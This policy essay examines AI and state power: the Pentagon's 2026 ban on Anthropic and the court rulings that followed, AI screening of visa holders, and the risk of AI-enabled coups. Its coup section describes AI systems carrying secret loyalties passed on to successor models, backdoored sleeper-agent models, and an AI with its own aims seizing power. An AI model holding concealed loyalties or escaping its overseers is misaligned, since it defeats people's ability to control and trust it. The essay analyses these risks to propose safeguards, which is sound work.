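In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". The following January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered similar wording into all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that existing law did not foresee what AI could do with information about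 Americans. An agency can legally buy some personal data, such as phone locations, without a warrant. Analysts could never read all of it, but AI could turn it into profiles of millions of people, so a promise to obey the law did not reassure Anthropic.

The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either use, and Lin's account contains no evidence that it had planned one. The two sides were arguing about who would decide later. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit, and officials who work for the president usually make the first judgement about what the law allows.

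Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they treated Anthropic as both essential and too dangerous to buy from. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

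### What the Defense Production Act allows

The president can use the act to direct scarce materials and to make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. He can also help companies expand production through loans or guaranteed purchases, and demand information from them. Anyone who deliberately disobeys a priority order risks a fine of up to 10,000 dollars or a year in prison.

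Presidents have mostly used the act on heavy industry. jhallard recounts that they first used it for steel and ships, then to help build up aluminium and titanium production, and later to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. The government usually made it profitable for companies to do what it wanted.

How the Defense Production Act applied to Anthropic would have depended on what Hegseth ordered. He might have demanded the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. Federal rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon could have replied that terms of sale mean things like price and payment, and that a steelmaker has no say in where the army sends its tanks. It could also have argued that the policy wasn't a fixed term, since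 Anthropic had already loosened it for the military.

An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. Because of how Anthropic trained it, Claude can refuse a request even if the contract permits it. In jhallard's story of a forced retraining, Anthropic first objects that it has no equally capable model without the refusals. The rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Researchers don't fully understand how training a model to behave well affects its abilities, so the government could not specify exactly what it was ordering. Some lawyers also think forcing a company to change what its model says could violate the company's freedom of speech.

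No court had to settle any of this, because the government chose the supply-chain label instead.

### The ban

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, his post barred even a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. Several agencies blocked Claude within hours.

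The Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. The label is normally for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, had written the four-page memo justifying the decision. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim, because the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems does not change and Anthropic cannot access it. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

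On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Anthropic could have withstood losing the Pentagon's own business, but losing everyone else who dealt with the military was a much more serious threat. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the ban, and Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 as a result, many times the value of its Pentagon contract. The government therefore had a great deal of power over a company in which it owned no shares.

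### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, because the two supply-chain laws send challenges to different courts. On 26 March, 27 days after the posts, Lin temporarily blocked the ban. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

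The government did better in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they did not want to manage how the military obtained AI while the United States was at war with Iran. That designation has therefore stayed in force since March.

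On 25 September the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The result depended largely on the wording of the law, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought only its actions mattered.

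Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress did not mean to include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority's definition does seem very broad. Every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this definition the Pentagon could label almost any of them a supply chain risk. The same reasoning might apply to law-following AI, which is designed to refuse illegal orders.

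The courts also disagreed about the cause of the ban. In their April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Washington judges traced it to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, while Lin traced it to Anthropic's public criticism. The timing supports Lin, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and its records showed no concern about sabotage until after the argument became public. But Anthropic refused the terms and criticised the government in the same week, so the timing alone can't fully separate the two causes. Michael's friendly email is better evidence for Lin's view, since someone who feared that Anthropic would commit sabotage would not have been trying to close a deal with it.

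The Pentagon had a reasonable practical worry that Claude might refuse requests unexpectedly. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nobody suspected malice, but an unexpected refusal could be much more dangerous in a war. That risk was a good reason to test Claude carefully or buy another model, but not to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

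### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not seem to have ruled on the request by early December.

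For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other agencies can still use it. The government has kept using Anthropic's models during the dispute. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. By April, according to news reports in the court's record, the National Security Agency and NASA had started using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software.

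On 20 November, Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk on television. He said its terms prevented the Pentagon from using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two in Lin's account, which the government did not dispute in her court.

### Who was checking whom

Anthropic's supporters see it as a private company that stood up to a government that wanted fewer limits on its power. Seventeen former national security officials, including some who had served Republican presidents, urged the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. They warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor", and that developers would stop adding safeguards the Pentagon might dislike (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Employees of OpenAI and Google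 also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Hegseth saw an unelected company trying to seize a "veto" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, makes a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the Pentagon cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone them for permission when it needed an exception. If so, a general would understandably object, since he could be waiting for a software company's approval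 during an attack.

Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude for two purposes, but "veto" is too strong a word for this because it could not stop the military from using another model for them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. A supplier's refusal is closer to a veto when nobody else sells anything as good. That may have been partly true here, since Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

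Competitors were ready to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban and accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. It said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, mainly by citing existing laws and policies. It also said it would keep its own safeguards. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard a few days earlier. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". After public criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentionally using its models for surveillance of Americans.

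Private ownership therefore provided a real but weak check. Anthropic's refusal started a public argument that probably pushed a competitor into promising more than it had at first, but it did not keep the technology from the government. Other companies also saw how much they could lose by refusing.

Neither Amodei nor Hegseth is very well suited to decide whether the government may use AI to watch everyone, which weakens both sides' arguments. Congress could decide instead, and its decision would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, whereas Anthropic's terms could bind only customers who wanted Claude.

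### If the state had owned Claude

If Claude had belonged to a national laboratory, Hegseth or the president could have told the laboratory to remove the restrictions, without needing a contract, and could have replaced a director who refused. There would have been no company to negotiate for three months, publish its reasons and sue.

The director would also have had a weaker legal case. Courts let the government restrict the speech of its own employees, and to a lesser extent its contractors, more than the speech of the general public. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, so a director could lose her job for writing a memo against using Claude for surveillance. Lin refused to treat Anthropic like an employee because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract and had used state power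 to punish the company. It would be much more ordinary for a president to dismiss the head of a public laboratory.

Much of what voters know about this dispute comes from emails and sworn statements that the lawsuits made public. In a state laboratory, the same argument would probably have taken place in secret, and voters might never have heard about it unless someone leaked it.

Owning shares would have changed less. With a passive stake like the one OpenAI reportedly offered, the government would have had no vote on Anthropic's terms, but it would have had a financial reason to leave the company alone. Anthropic's shares fell by about a tenth between the close on their first day of trading and the next morning. Freedom Bunker quotes Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon complaining that Michael had chosen a bad day to attack the company on television. For a government with 5 per cent of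 a company worth 1.5 trillion dollars, a fall of that size would mean a paper loss of 7.5 billion:

0.05 × $1.5 trillion × 0.1 = $7.5 billion

That might have made officials more cautious about the ban, but also reluctant to impose a safety rule that Anthropic deserved. Under Senator Sanders's bill, the government would have controlled half the votes, and commissioners loyal to the president could have pressed for new managers who would accept the Pentagon's terms.

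One advantage of state ownership is that Congress could write permanent limits into the law that created the laboratory. A later chief executive could not drop them to win a contract, as the head of any private company can. But Congress would have to agree on those limits, and the public would have to trust the laboratory to report when officials broke them.

### Screening visa holders' posts

The surveillance Anthropic worried about was hypothetical, but by then the government had already been looking through the social media posts of foreigners living in the United States. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas or other terrorist groups. Officials called the programme "Catch and Revoke". Later that month the secretary of state, Marco Rubio,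 said he might have cancelled more than 300 visas.

One belonged to Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper urging the university to take seriously a call to sell its investments linked to Israel. Masked officers arrested her on the street on 25 March 2025. A federal judge freed her on 9 May, after 45 days in detention.

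It is unclear how much AI contributed to any of this. The best public evidence comes from a trial in Boston that July, in a lawsuit two academic associations brought against the government. Peter Hatch, a senior immigration official, testified that his office had assigned a special team of analysts to investigate student protesters. They worked through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous operators list people they accuse of hating Israel or Jews. The analysts then wrote reports on between 100 and 200 people. This part of the screening seems to have relied mainly on a private blacklist and human analysts. The State Department may also have used AI, but nobody has shown publicly that software picked out Öztürk or anyone else.

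In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that Rubio and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had deliberately targeted noncitizens for supporting the Palestinians, to frighten others into silence. The government had denied that such a policy existed. Young held that people lawfully in the country have the same right to free speech as citizens. A court has therefore found that the government punished people for their opinions, but its use of AI to find them remains an allegation. Three unions sued over the monitoring in October 2025, claiming that the government was using AI to watch for opinions it disliked.

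A related programme that had nothing to do with speech provides better evidence of automation. In spring 2025 immigration officials compared the names of about 1.3 million foreign students with a national crime database. An official later told a court that 10 to 20 people had run the comparison and found about 6,400 matches. The government then terminated thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their legal status, in some cases over traffic offences or charges that prosecutors had dropped. Students sued across the country, dozens of judges ruled for them, and on 25 April the government began restoring the records.

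The courts could work this quickly because the students knew what had happened to them and could ask for a simple remedy. The policy on speech was harder to stop. Young did not order a remedy until January 2026, ten months after the academics sued, and he limited it mainly to members of the two associations. Some professors had testified that they stopped going to protests or writing about the war in Gaza because they feared deportation. The remedy could not undo those months of self-censorship, and courts may never hear about students who delete their old posts for the same reason.

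China's police have far more cameras and face no independent judges, but these cases show that a democracy can also discourage protest by watching a fairly small group. Anthropic's restriction might not have helped, because it covered mass surveillance of Americans and most of the people in these cases were not American.

### The order on ideological neutrality

The government has also tried to influence what AI models say. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model should give truthful answers and admit when it is uncertain, and its developer should not deliberately build partisan or ideological opinions into it. Government guidance in December 2025 told agencies to put these requirements into their contracts. A company that breaks them can lose its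 contract and have to pay for removing its model.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule. A citizen who asks a government chatbot about her benefits should not get a political lecture, and the order cites a real failure in which a model changed the race of historical figures when asked for pictures of them. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Companies can show compliance by disclosing some of the instructions they give their models, without revealing the weights.

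But the order itself is not very neutral. Its only named example of an ideological "dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it defines to include ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists debate how well the evidence supports these ideas, and a model's fair description of that debate could still annoy an official who thinks the ideas are nonsense. A future Democratic president could keep the same principles and replace the example with a right-wing one.

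Nobody has shown that a company made its public model more conservative because of the order. Critics fear that this could happen, because training a separate model for the government is expensive and a company might prefer to make one that satisfies everybody. The order does not seem to have faced a serious test in court. It would be hard to challenge because the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, and a company that wanted federal contracts would risk annoying its customer by suing. Unlike China's rules for chatbots, the order leaves companies free to sell any model they like to other customers.

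That freedom depends on the existence of models the government doesn't own. If most people used a state-owned model, the president could apply the same two principles to it without a contract, and users who thought its answers had become slanted would have fewer other models to consult.

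## Whether AI could replace soldiers and officials who can refuse orders

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was a separate company with lawyers and other customers. Individual soldiers and officials have much less protection when they refuse orders, but rulers have always needed a great many of them to cooperate. A president who wants to stay in power after losing an election needs police to arrest his opponents and clerks to ignore the vote count. If AI could do this work, he might need only the few people who control it.

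A toy model shows why the number matters. Suppose a ruler needs k groups of people, such as regiments and ministries, and each will obey an illegal order with probability p. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is pᵏ. With p at 90 per cent, that gives:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent if he needs twenty groups

0.9² = 81 per cent if he needs two

In the second case, the ruler needs fewer people to obey, but nobody is more willing to do so. In real life, people don't decide independently, because they watch what everyone else is doing.

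### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in communist East Germany, to demand reform. The government had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen to stop them, although some of the militiamen had stayed at home. The city's acting party leader telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, who was responsible for security in the national leadership, did not call back in time, and the local commanders withdrew their forces instead of attacking such a large crowd. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

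This was hesitation more than open refusal, but it was enough to let the march go ahead. Software with standing orders to break up any illegal march would not have needed to call Berlin for instructions.

In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev. They included the heads of the army, the police and the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly all of the country's armed force. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, was in the Russian parliament building with thousands of supporters outside. The plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to lead an assault on the building, but the unit's officers decided against it, and several army generals also held back. Accounts differ on whether anyone gave a final order to attack. The coup collapsed on its third day.

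In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the students in Beijing's Tiananmen Square, but his refusal did not spread. The leadership arrested him, and he later went to prison. Crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter the city, so the leadership withdrew them and brought in units from across the country. On the night of 3 June these troops, including Xu's old army, shot their way to the square, killing at least several hundred people.

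China's leaders had two weeks to find soldiers who would obey, while the Moscow plotters had three days. Refusal protects the public if it spreads faster than the ruler can replace those who refuse.

Twenty robot units running the same AI model would probably all make the same decision, so the chance that they all obey would be close to p, the chance that one obeys, instead of p²⁰. If the model were sure to refuse, the outcome would be better than in Beijing, because the ruler could not look for a more obedient copy. But he might be able to retrain the model, and then every unit would obey.

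### Civil resistance and defections

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and the violent ones 26 per cent.

Chenoweth and Stephan's main explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract far more people, including soldiers' relatives and neighbours. The largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60 per cent chance of winning over part of the security forces. Such defections occurred in roughly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns and a third of the successful violent ones. The other successful nonviolent campaigns won without defections, presumably through other pressure, such as strikes and boycotts. AI could weaken strikes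 too, if it did the strikers' jobs.

Critics have questioned these figures. The data may leave out many nonviolent failures, because police can crush a small peaceful movement before anyone writes about it. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley argue in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that dividing campaigns into violent and nonviolent is too simple, because unarmed people who rioted also helped bring about democratic reforms. Soldiers also often change sides because they expect the government to fall, so some defections may be more a sign that a campaign is winning than a reason it wins.

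Protest has also become less effective. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65 per cent in the 1990s. Only 8 per cent of violent ones succeeded. Chenoweth thinks governments have learned to repress more cleverly, partly with digital surveillance, but also blames the movements themselves. Their average peak size fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. Most of this decline happened before AI could do much police work, so rulers were already getting better at keeping their soldiers loyal.

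None of these criticisms undermines the point that a government is in serious trouble when its soldiers stop obeying. A crowd that could persuade a nervous conscript to disobey would have no obvious way to persuade a drone.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this protection could disappear. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group uses AI in place of human supporters to seize power or extend it illegitimately. The group might be a president and his aides, some generals, or the managers of an AI company. The paper assumes AI that can match the best human experts in fields such as military strategy and hacking, and identifies three things that would make a coup more likely.

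One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. An army officer swears to defend a constitution, has studied what a lawful order is and may go to prison for following an unlawful one. An AI system follows whatever its developers trained it to follow. If a government replaced officers and officials with AI systems that simply obeyed the chain of command, the person at the top would control all of those systems.

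In a state-owned project, this could happen without anyone planning a coup. Officials would probably want military AI to follow orders reliably, and the head of government normally has final authority over those orders. A private company's chief executive could also have an AI workforce that obeyed only him, but he would have no army. He would first have to get his systems into the armed forces or build his own force, which would give the government a chance to notice.

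Developers could also train a model to seem impartial while secretly serving one person, and the model could pass this hidden loyalty on when it helped train its successors. The culprit might be an executive or a few engineers at a private company that sold the model to the government, or the director or a security official in a state project. Secrecy would make the loyalty harder to discover, especially if every ministry used the same model.

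Two experiments suggest that the possibility of hidden loyalties in AI deserves attention. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when they saw a particular cue, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, but the second suggests that outsiders need more than ordinary access to detect a hidden aim.

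The last of the three dangers is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better at planning or hacking than anything their opponents have. AI companies already use their newest models internally before releasing them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves, because the systems can speed up the companies' own research and widen their lead. They warn that a company could accumulate power this way without outsiders noticing, and that many of these concerns would remain if the company merged with a government project or came under soft nationalisation.

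A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the money it could earn by selling it, at least in the short run. A state project would not need that money, and it could classify the model, so even legislators might not know what the model could do. But a legislature could require a state project to give the legislature's own experts access. A law could also make a private company do this, but that would be harder.

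### What the paper proposes

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write rules that forbid their models from helping with a coup, which is one purpose of law-following AI. Several independent groups would test whether the models follow these rules and look for hidden loyalties. Developers would also need strong security against their own staff, so that nobody could secretly alter a model. They would tell outsiders what their best systems can do and how the company uses them.

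Governments would require all this by law and hire enough experts to check it. They would also set rules for their own use of AI. For example, they could buy military systems from several suppliers so that no one person or company controlled most of them. More than one branch of government would have access to the most capable models.

Most of these proposals would work against a disloyal engineer or an ambitious chief executive, but they are weaker against a head of government, who would be in charge of many of the people enforcing them. A developer that followed the paper's first recommendation could also lose its defence contracts under the D.C. Circuit's broad definition of manipulation in the Anthropic case.

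Sharing access with other branches of government is probably the best defence against a president, since it doesn't depend on his good will every day. But it would have to begin before a crisis, while he has no particular reason to resist it.

### How much work AI can do alone

AI cannot yet replace a government's staff. METR, which measures AI abilities, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

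Half the time is not good enough for most government work, though shorter tasks go better. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. With a time horizon of 16 hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is:

0.5^(t/16)

The system's success rate on a one-hour task is about 96 per cent, so an agency that gave it 10,000 one-hour cases would get roughly 420 of them wrong. This is only a rough guide because benefits claims differ from programming problems. Human officials also make mistakes.

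AI agents still need human supervision on long tasks. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. These were research tasks inside an AI company, where the staff know the systems well. A ministry with old databases and unwritten customs would probably need to intervene more often.

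This is some comfort, but a government that wants to frighten people can tolerate more mistakes than one that wants to pay the right pensions. If software wrongly flags 400 people out of 10,000 as dissidents, a democratic government faces a scandal. A dictator may not care about those errors, though he would care about mistakes by armed machines near his palace.

AI is also improving quickly, so governments' slowness to use it may protect people for longer than its limits will. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that used AI to find fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies it flagged did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the findings, and its follow-up was late and inconsistent. In 2023 the American government listed more than 1,000 uses of AI, most of which produced information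 or advice for people to act on.

Slow adoption protects some parts of the state less than others. A president planning to seize power could automate only the units he needed, without automating the tax office. Armed forces also adopt technology faster when they fear an enemy will get it first.

### Robots, factories and repairs

Governing by force takes physical work as well as office work, such as guarding a building or dragging a protester into a van, and robots are still far worse at this than AI models are at writing reports. By 2025 Ukraine was making millions of drones a year, but its army still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers and was short of infantry. Drones are good at destroying things, but they can't search a block of flats or run a prison.

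Machines also break down, and many of the people who repair them and supply the parts live abroad. A Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. A ruler who no longer needed his own citizens might still depend on several foreign governments. Roger Berkowitz's earlier point about the engineers also applies to the people who do repairs, since it is easier to keep repairing a machine than to shoot someone yourself.

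Supply chains matter more for staying in power than for seizing it. The Moscow plotters needed a few hundred reliable men for one night. If the machines already existed, a group could use them to seize power before a strike at the chip factory made any difference. To run the country afterward, the group would need millions of people to go to work until AI could replace them as well. Many of those people would have little choice but to work, since they would still need their wages.

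A coup leader would also have to trust the AI. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion of the paper *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone using AI to seize power could not easily have people monitor it at the same time, so an AI with its own aims could take power instead. That risk ought to make a sensible plotter hesitate, but it is less reassuring for the public, who would lose their influence whether the plotter or the AI won.

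### Rivals, courts and parliaments

A president's opponents could have AI too. Courts could use it to review thousands of government decisions, and journalists to search public records for signs of a plot. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that warnings about permanent catastrophe underestimate the institutions that have kept liberal societies going despite similar predictions. They defend markets and democracy as the best system even for a far future transformed by AI.

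Industrialisation brought slums, huge strikes and revolutionary parties, and many people expected it to destroy liberal government. Bullock and colleagues recount how democracies instead responded with social insurance and formal bargaining between employers and unions. But they also cite research by van Noort, who argued that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Governments adapted partly because workers could cause them so much trouble. AI that replaced those workers would remove some of the pressure that helped liberal institutions survive industrialisation.

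South Korea's institutions worked well when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 of the assembly's 300 members had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. Commanders later testified that Yoon had told them to drag the members out, which he denied. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

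The assembly and the court both did their jobs, but many soldiers also gave the assembly time to vote by moving slowly and avoiding force. Better AI would have helped the lawmakers little if obedient machines had locked them out. A judge with an excellent AI assistant also still needs somebody to carry out the ruling.

Rivals are a stronger check when they control armed forces or essential services. In the United States, state governors command National Guard units unless the president calls them into federal service, and private companies run most of the data centres. If the governors and companies had AI about as good as the president's, the president could not be confident of defeating them.

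### A state can also be too weak

So far the danger has been a state with too much power. Bullock and his co-authors also worry about the opposite. They use an idea from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while the state and society are roughly equal in strength. If the state becomes much stronger, it turns into a "despotic Leviathan" that can do what it likes to its citizens. If it is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights, it is an "absent Leviathan". (Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.)

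AI could push a country in either direction. The state could use it to read everyone's messages and enforce every rule. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which had to recall its self-driving software in 2022 because the cars rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police mostly ignore it. Officials make many bad laws bearable by overlooking harmless offences, and automatic enforcement would remove this small, everyday form of refusal.

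They also expect automated agencies to concentrate decisions in fewer hands unless those agencies deliberately give other people a say. In a traditional welfare office, many officials each decide some of the cases, but in a fully automated one, whoever sets up the system decides them all and the staff supervise the machines.

The state becomes too weak if criminals, companies and ordinary citizens get good AI much sooner than officials do. Companies could hide their income in arrangements that no tax inspector could follow. AI agents acting for millions of people could send agencies more claims and appeals than their staff could read. People might then stop relying on the government and pay private firms for security or for settling disputes, which would leave poor people with very little protection.

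A serious argument for some public ownership is that a government with its own models would have people who understood AI, and it could not lose its tools because a supplier raised the price or cancelled a contract. But the state could get much of this from a modest public model or ordinary purchases, without owning every leading company.

The corridor can also vary in width. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) plots countries by the power of their society and of their state. Following Acemoglu and Robinson, it draws the corridor wider where both are strong, because liberty is then easier to sustain. The boundaries are only illustrative. By the same reasoning, a state with powerful AI need not be a threat if courts, local governments, unions and newspapers also become more powerful, and the danger is greatest when only the state gets the AI.

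### What public ownership changes

Public ownership would change who gives the AI its orders. Today, a president who wants to misuse a leading model usually needs a company to cooperate, and a chief executive who wants to seize power has to overcome the government. If the state owned the company outright, the same person could command both the soldiers and the models.

Whether this makes a coup more likely depends on whether an AI company could carry one out alone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a president and a chief executive each have a 2 per cent chance of attempting a coup if they can, and that their decisions are independent. If the president can act alone because the state owns the company, the chance of an attempt is 2 per cent. With a private company, there are two possibilities:

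0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 per cent if each needs the other

1 − (0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 4 per cent if either can act alone

Private ownership is much safer in the first case and about twice as dangerous in the second. For now the first case seems closer to the truth, because AI companies have no armed forces and governments can arrest their managers. The first case would fit less well if companies' systems ran most of the army, or if a company's private models were far ahead of the government's. A president can also threaten a company until it cooperates, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows, so companies are not fully free to refuse.

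This supports giving the state strong powers to inspect AI companies before it takes them over. Inspection makes it harder for a chief executive to act alone, and it doesn't give the president command of the company. A passive stake would change little, since it brings neither command of the AI nor special access to it. Soft nationalisation could give a president much of the same command as full nationalisation, and a company that depended on government contracts would be less likely to refuse him.

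Who else has access to the AI matters as much as who gives the orders. A nationalised laboratory whose models were also available to the courts, the opposition and the public would be safer than a private company that served only the army. A public option with open weights gives the widest access, though a model as weak as Apertus would not help anyone resist a government with a much better one. Publishing a very capable model would also give it to criminals, which could weaken the state in the way Bullock and his co-authors fear.

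Giving the legislature and the courts access to a model avoids most of the security risk of sharing it widely, because few people would have access. They would need their own experts, and their own computers that the president could not switch off. A law could provide these while AI still needs human supervision and soldiers can still refuse orders. A president who tried to ignore the law would then need help from people who could refuse.

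## Safeguards for state-owned AI, tested on Australia's Robodebt scheme

A law about AI protects people only if officials follow it or somebody makes them. Australia's debt-collection programme, which became known as Robodebt, showed this. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to claim money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments, and it had no legal basis for the way it calculated their debts. The programme ran for more than four years even though Australia had elections, independent courts, a free press, a tribunal for appeals and an ombudsman who investigates complaints against the government.

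The software was far simpler than any AI model, since it had to do little more than divide by 26. But the case shows how the checks on an automated state programme can fail, and it provides a test for the safeguards people propose for state-owned AI.

### How the software invented debts

Many Australians on unemployment or student payments must report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid them over a whole year. Before 2015, officials compared the two records, picked out the people with the largest discrepancies, and often asked them and their employers for details, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who led the appeals tribunal. Robodebt removed most of this human work. Its software divided the yearly figure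 evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as what the person had actually earned each fortnight.

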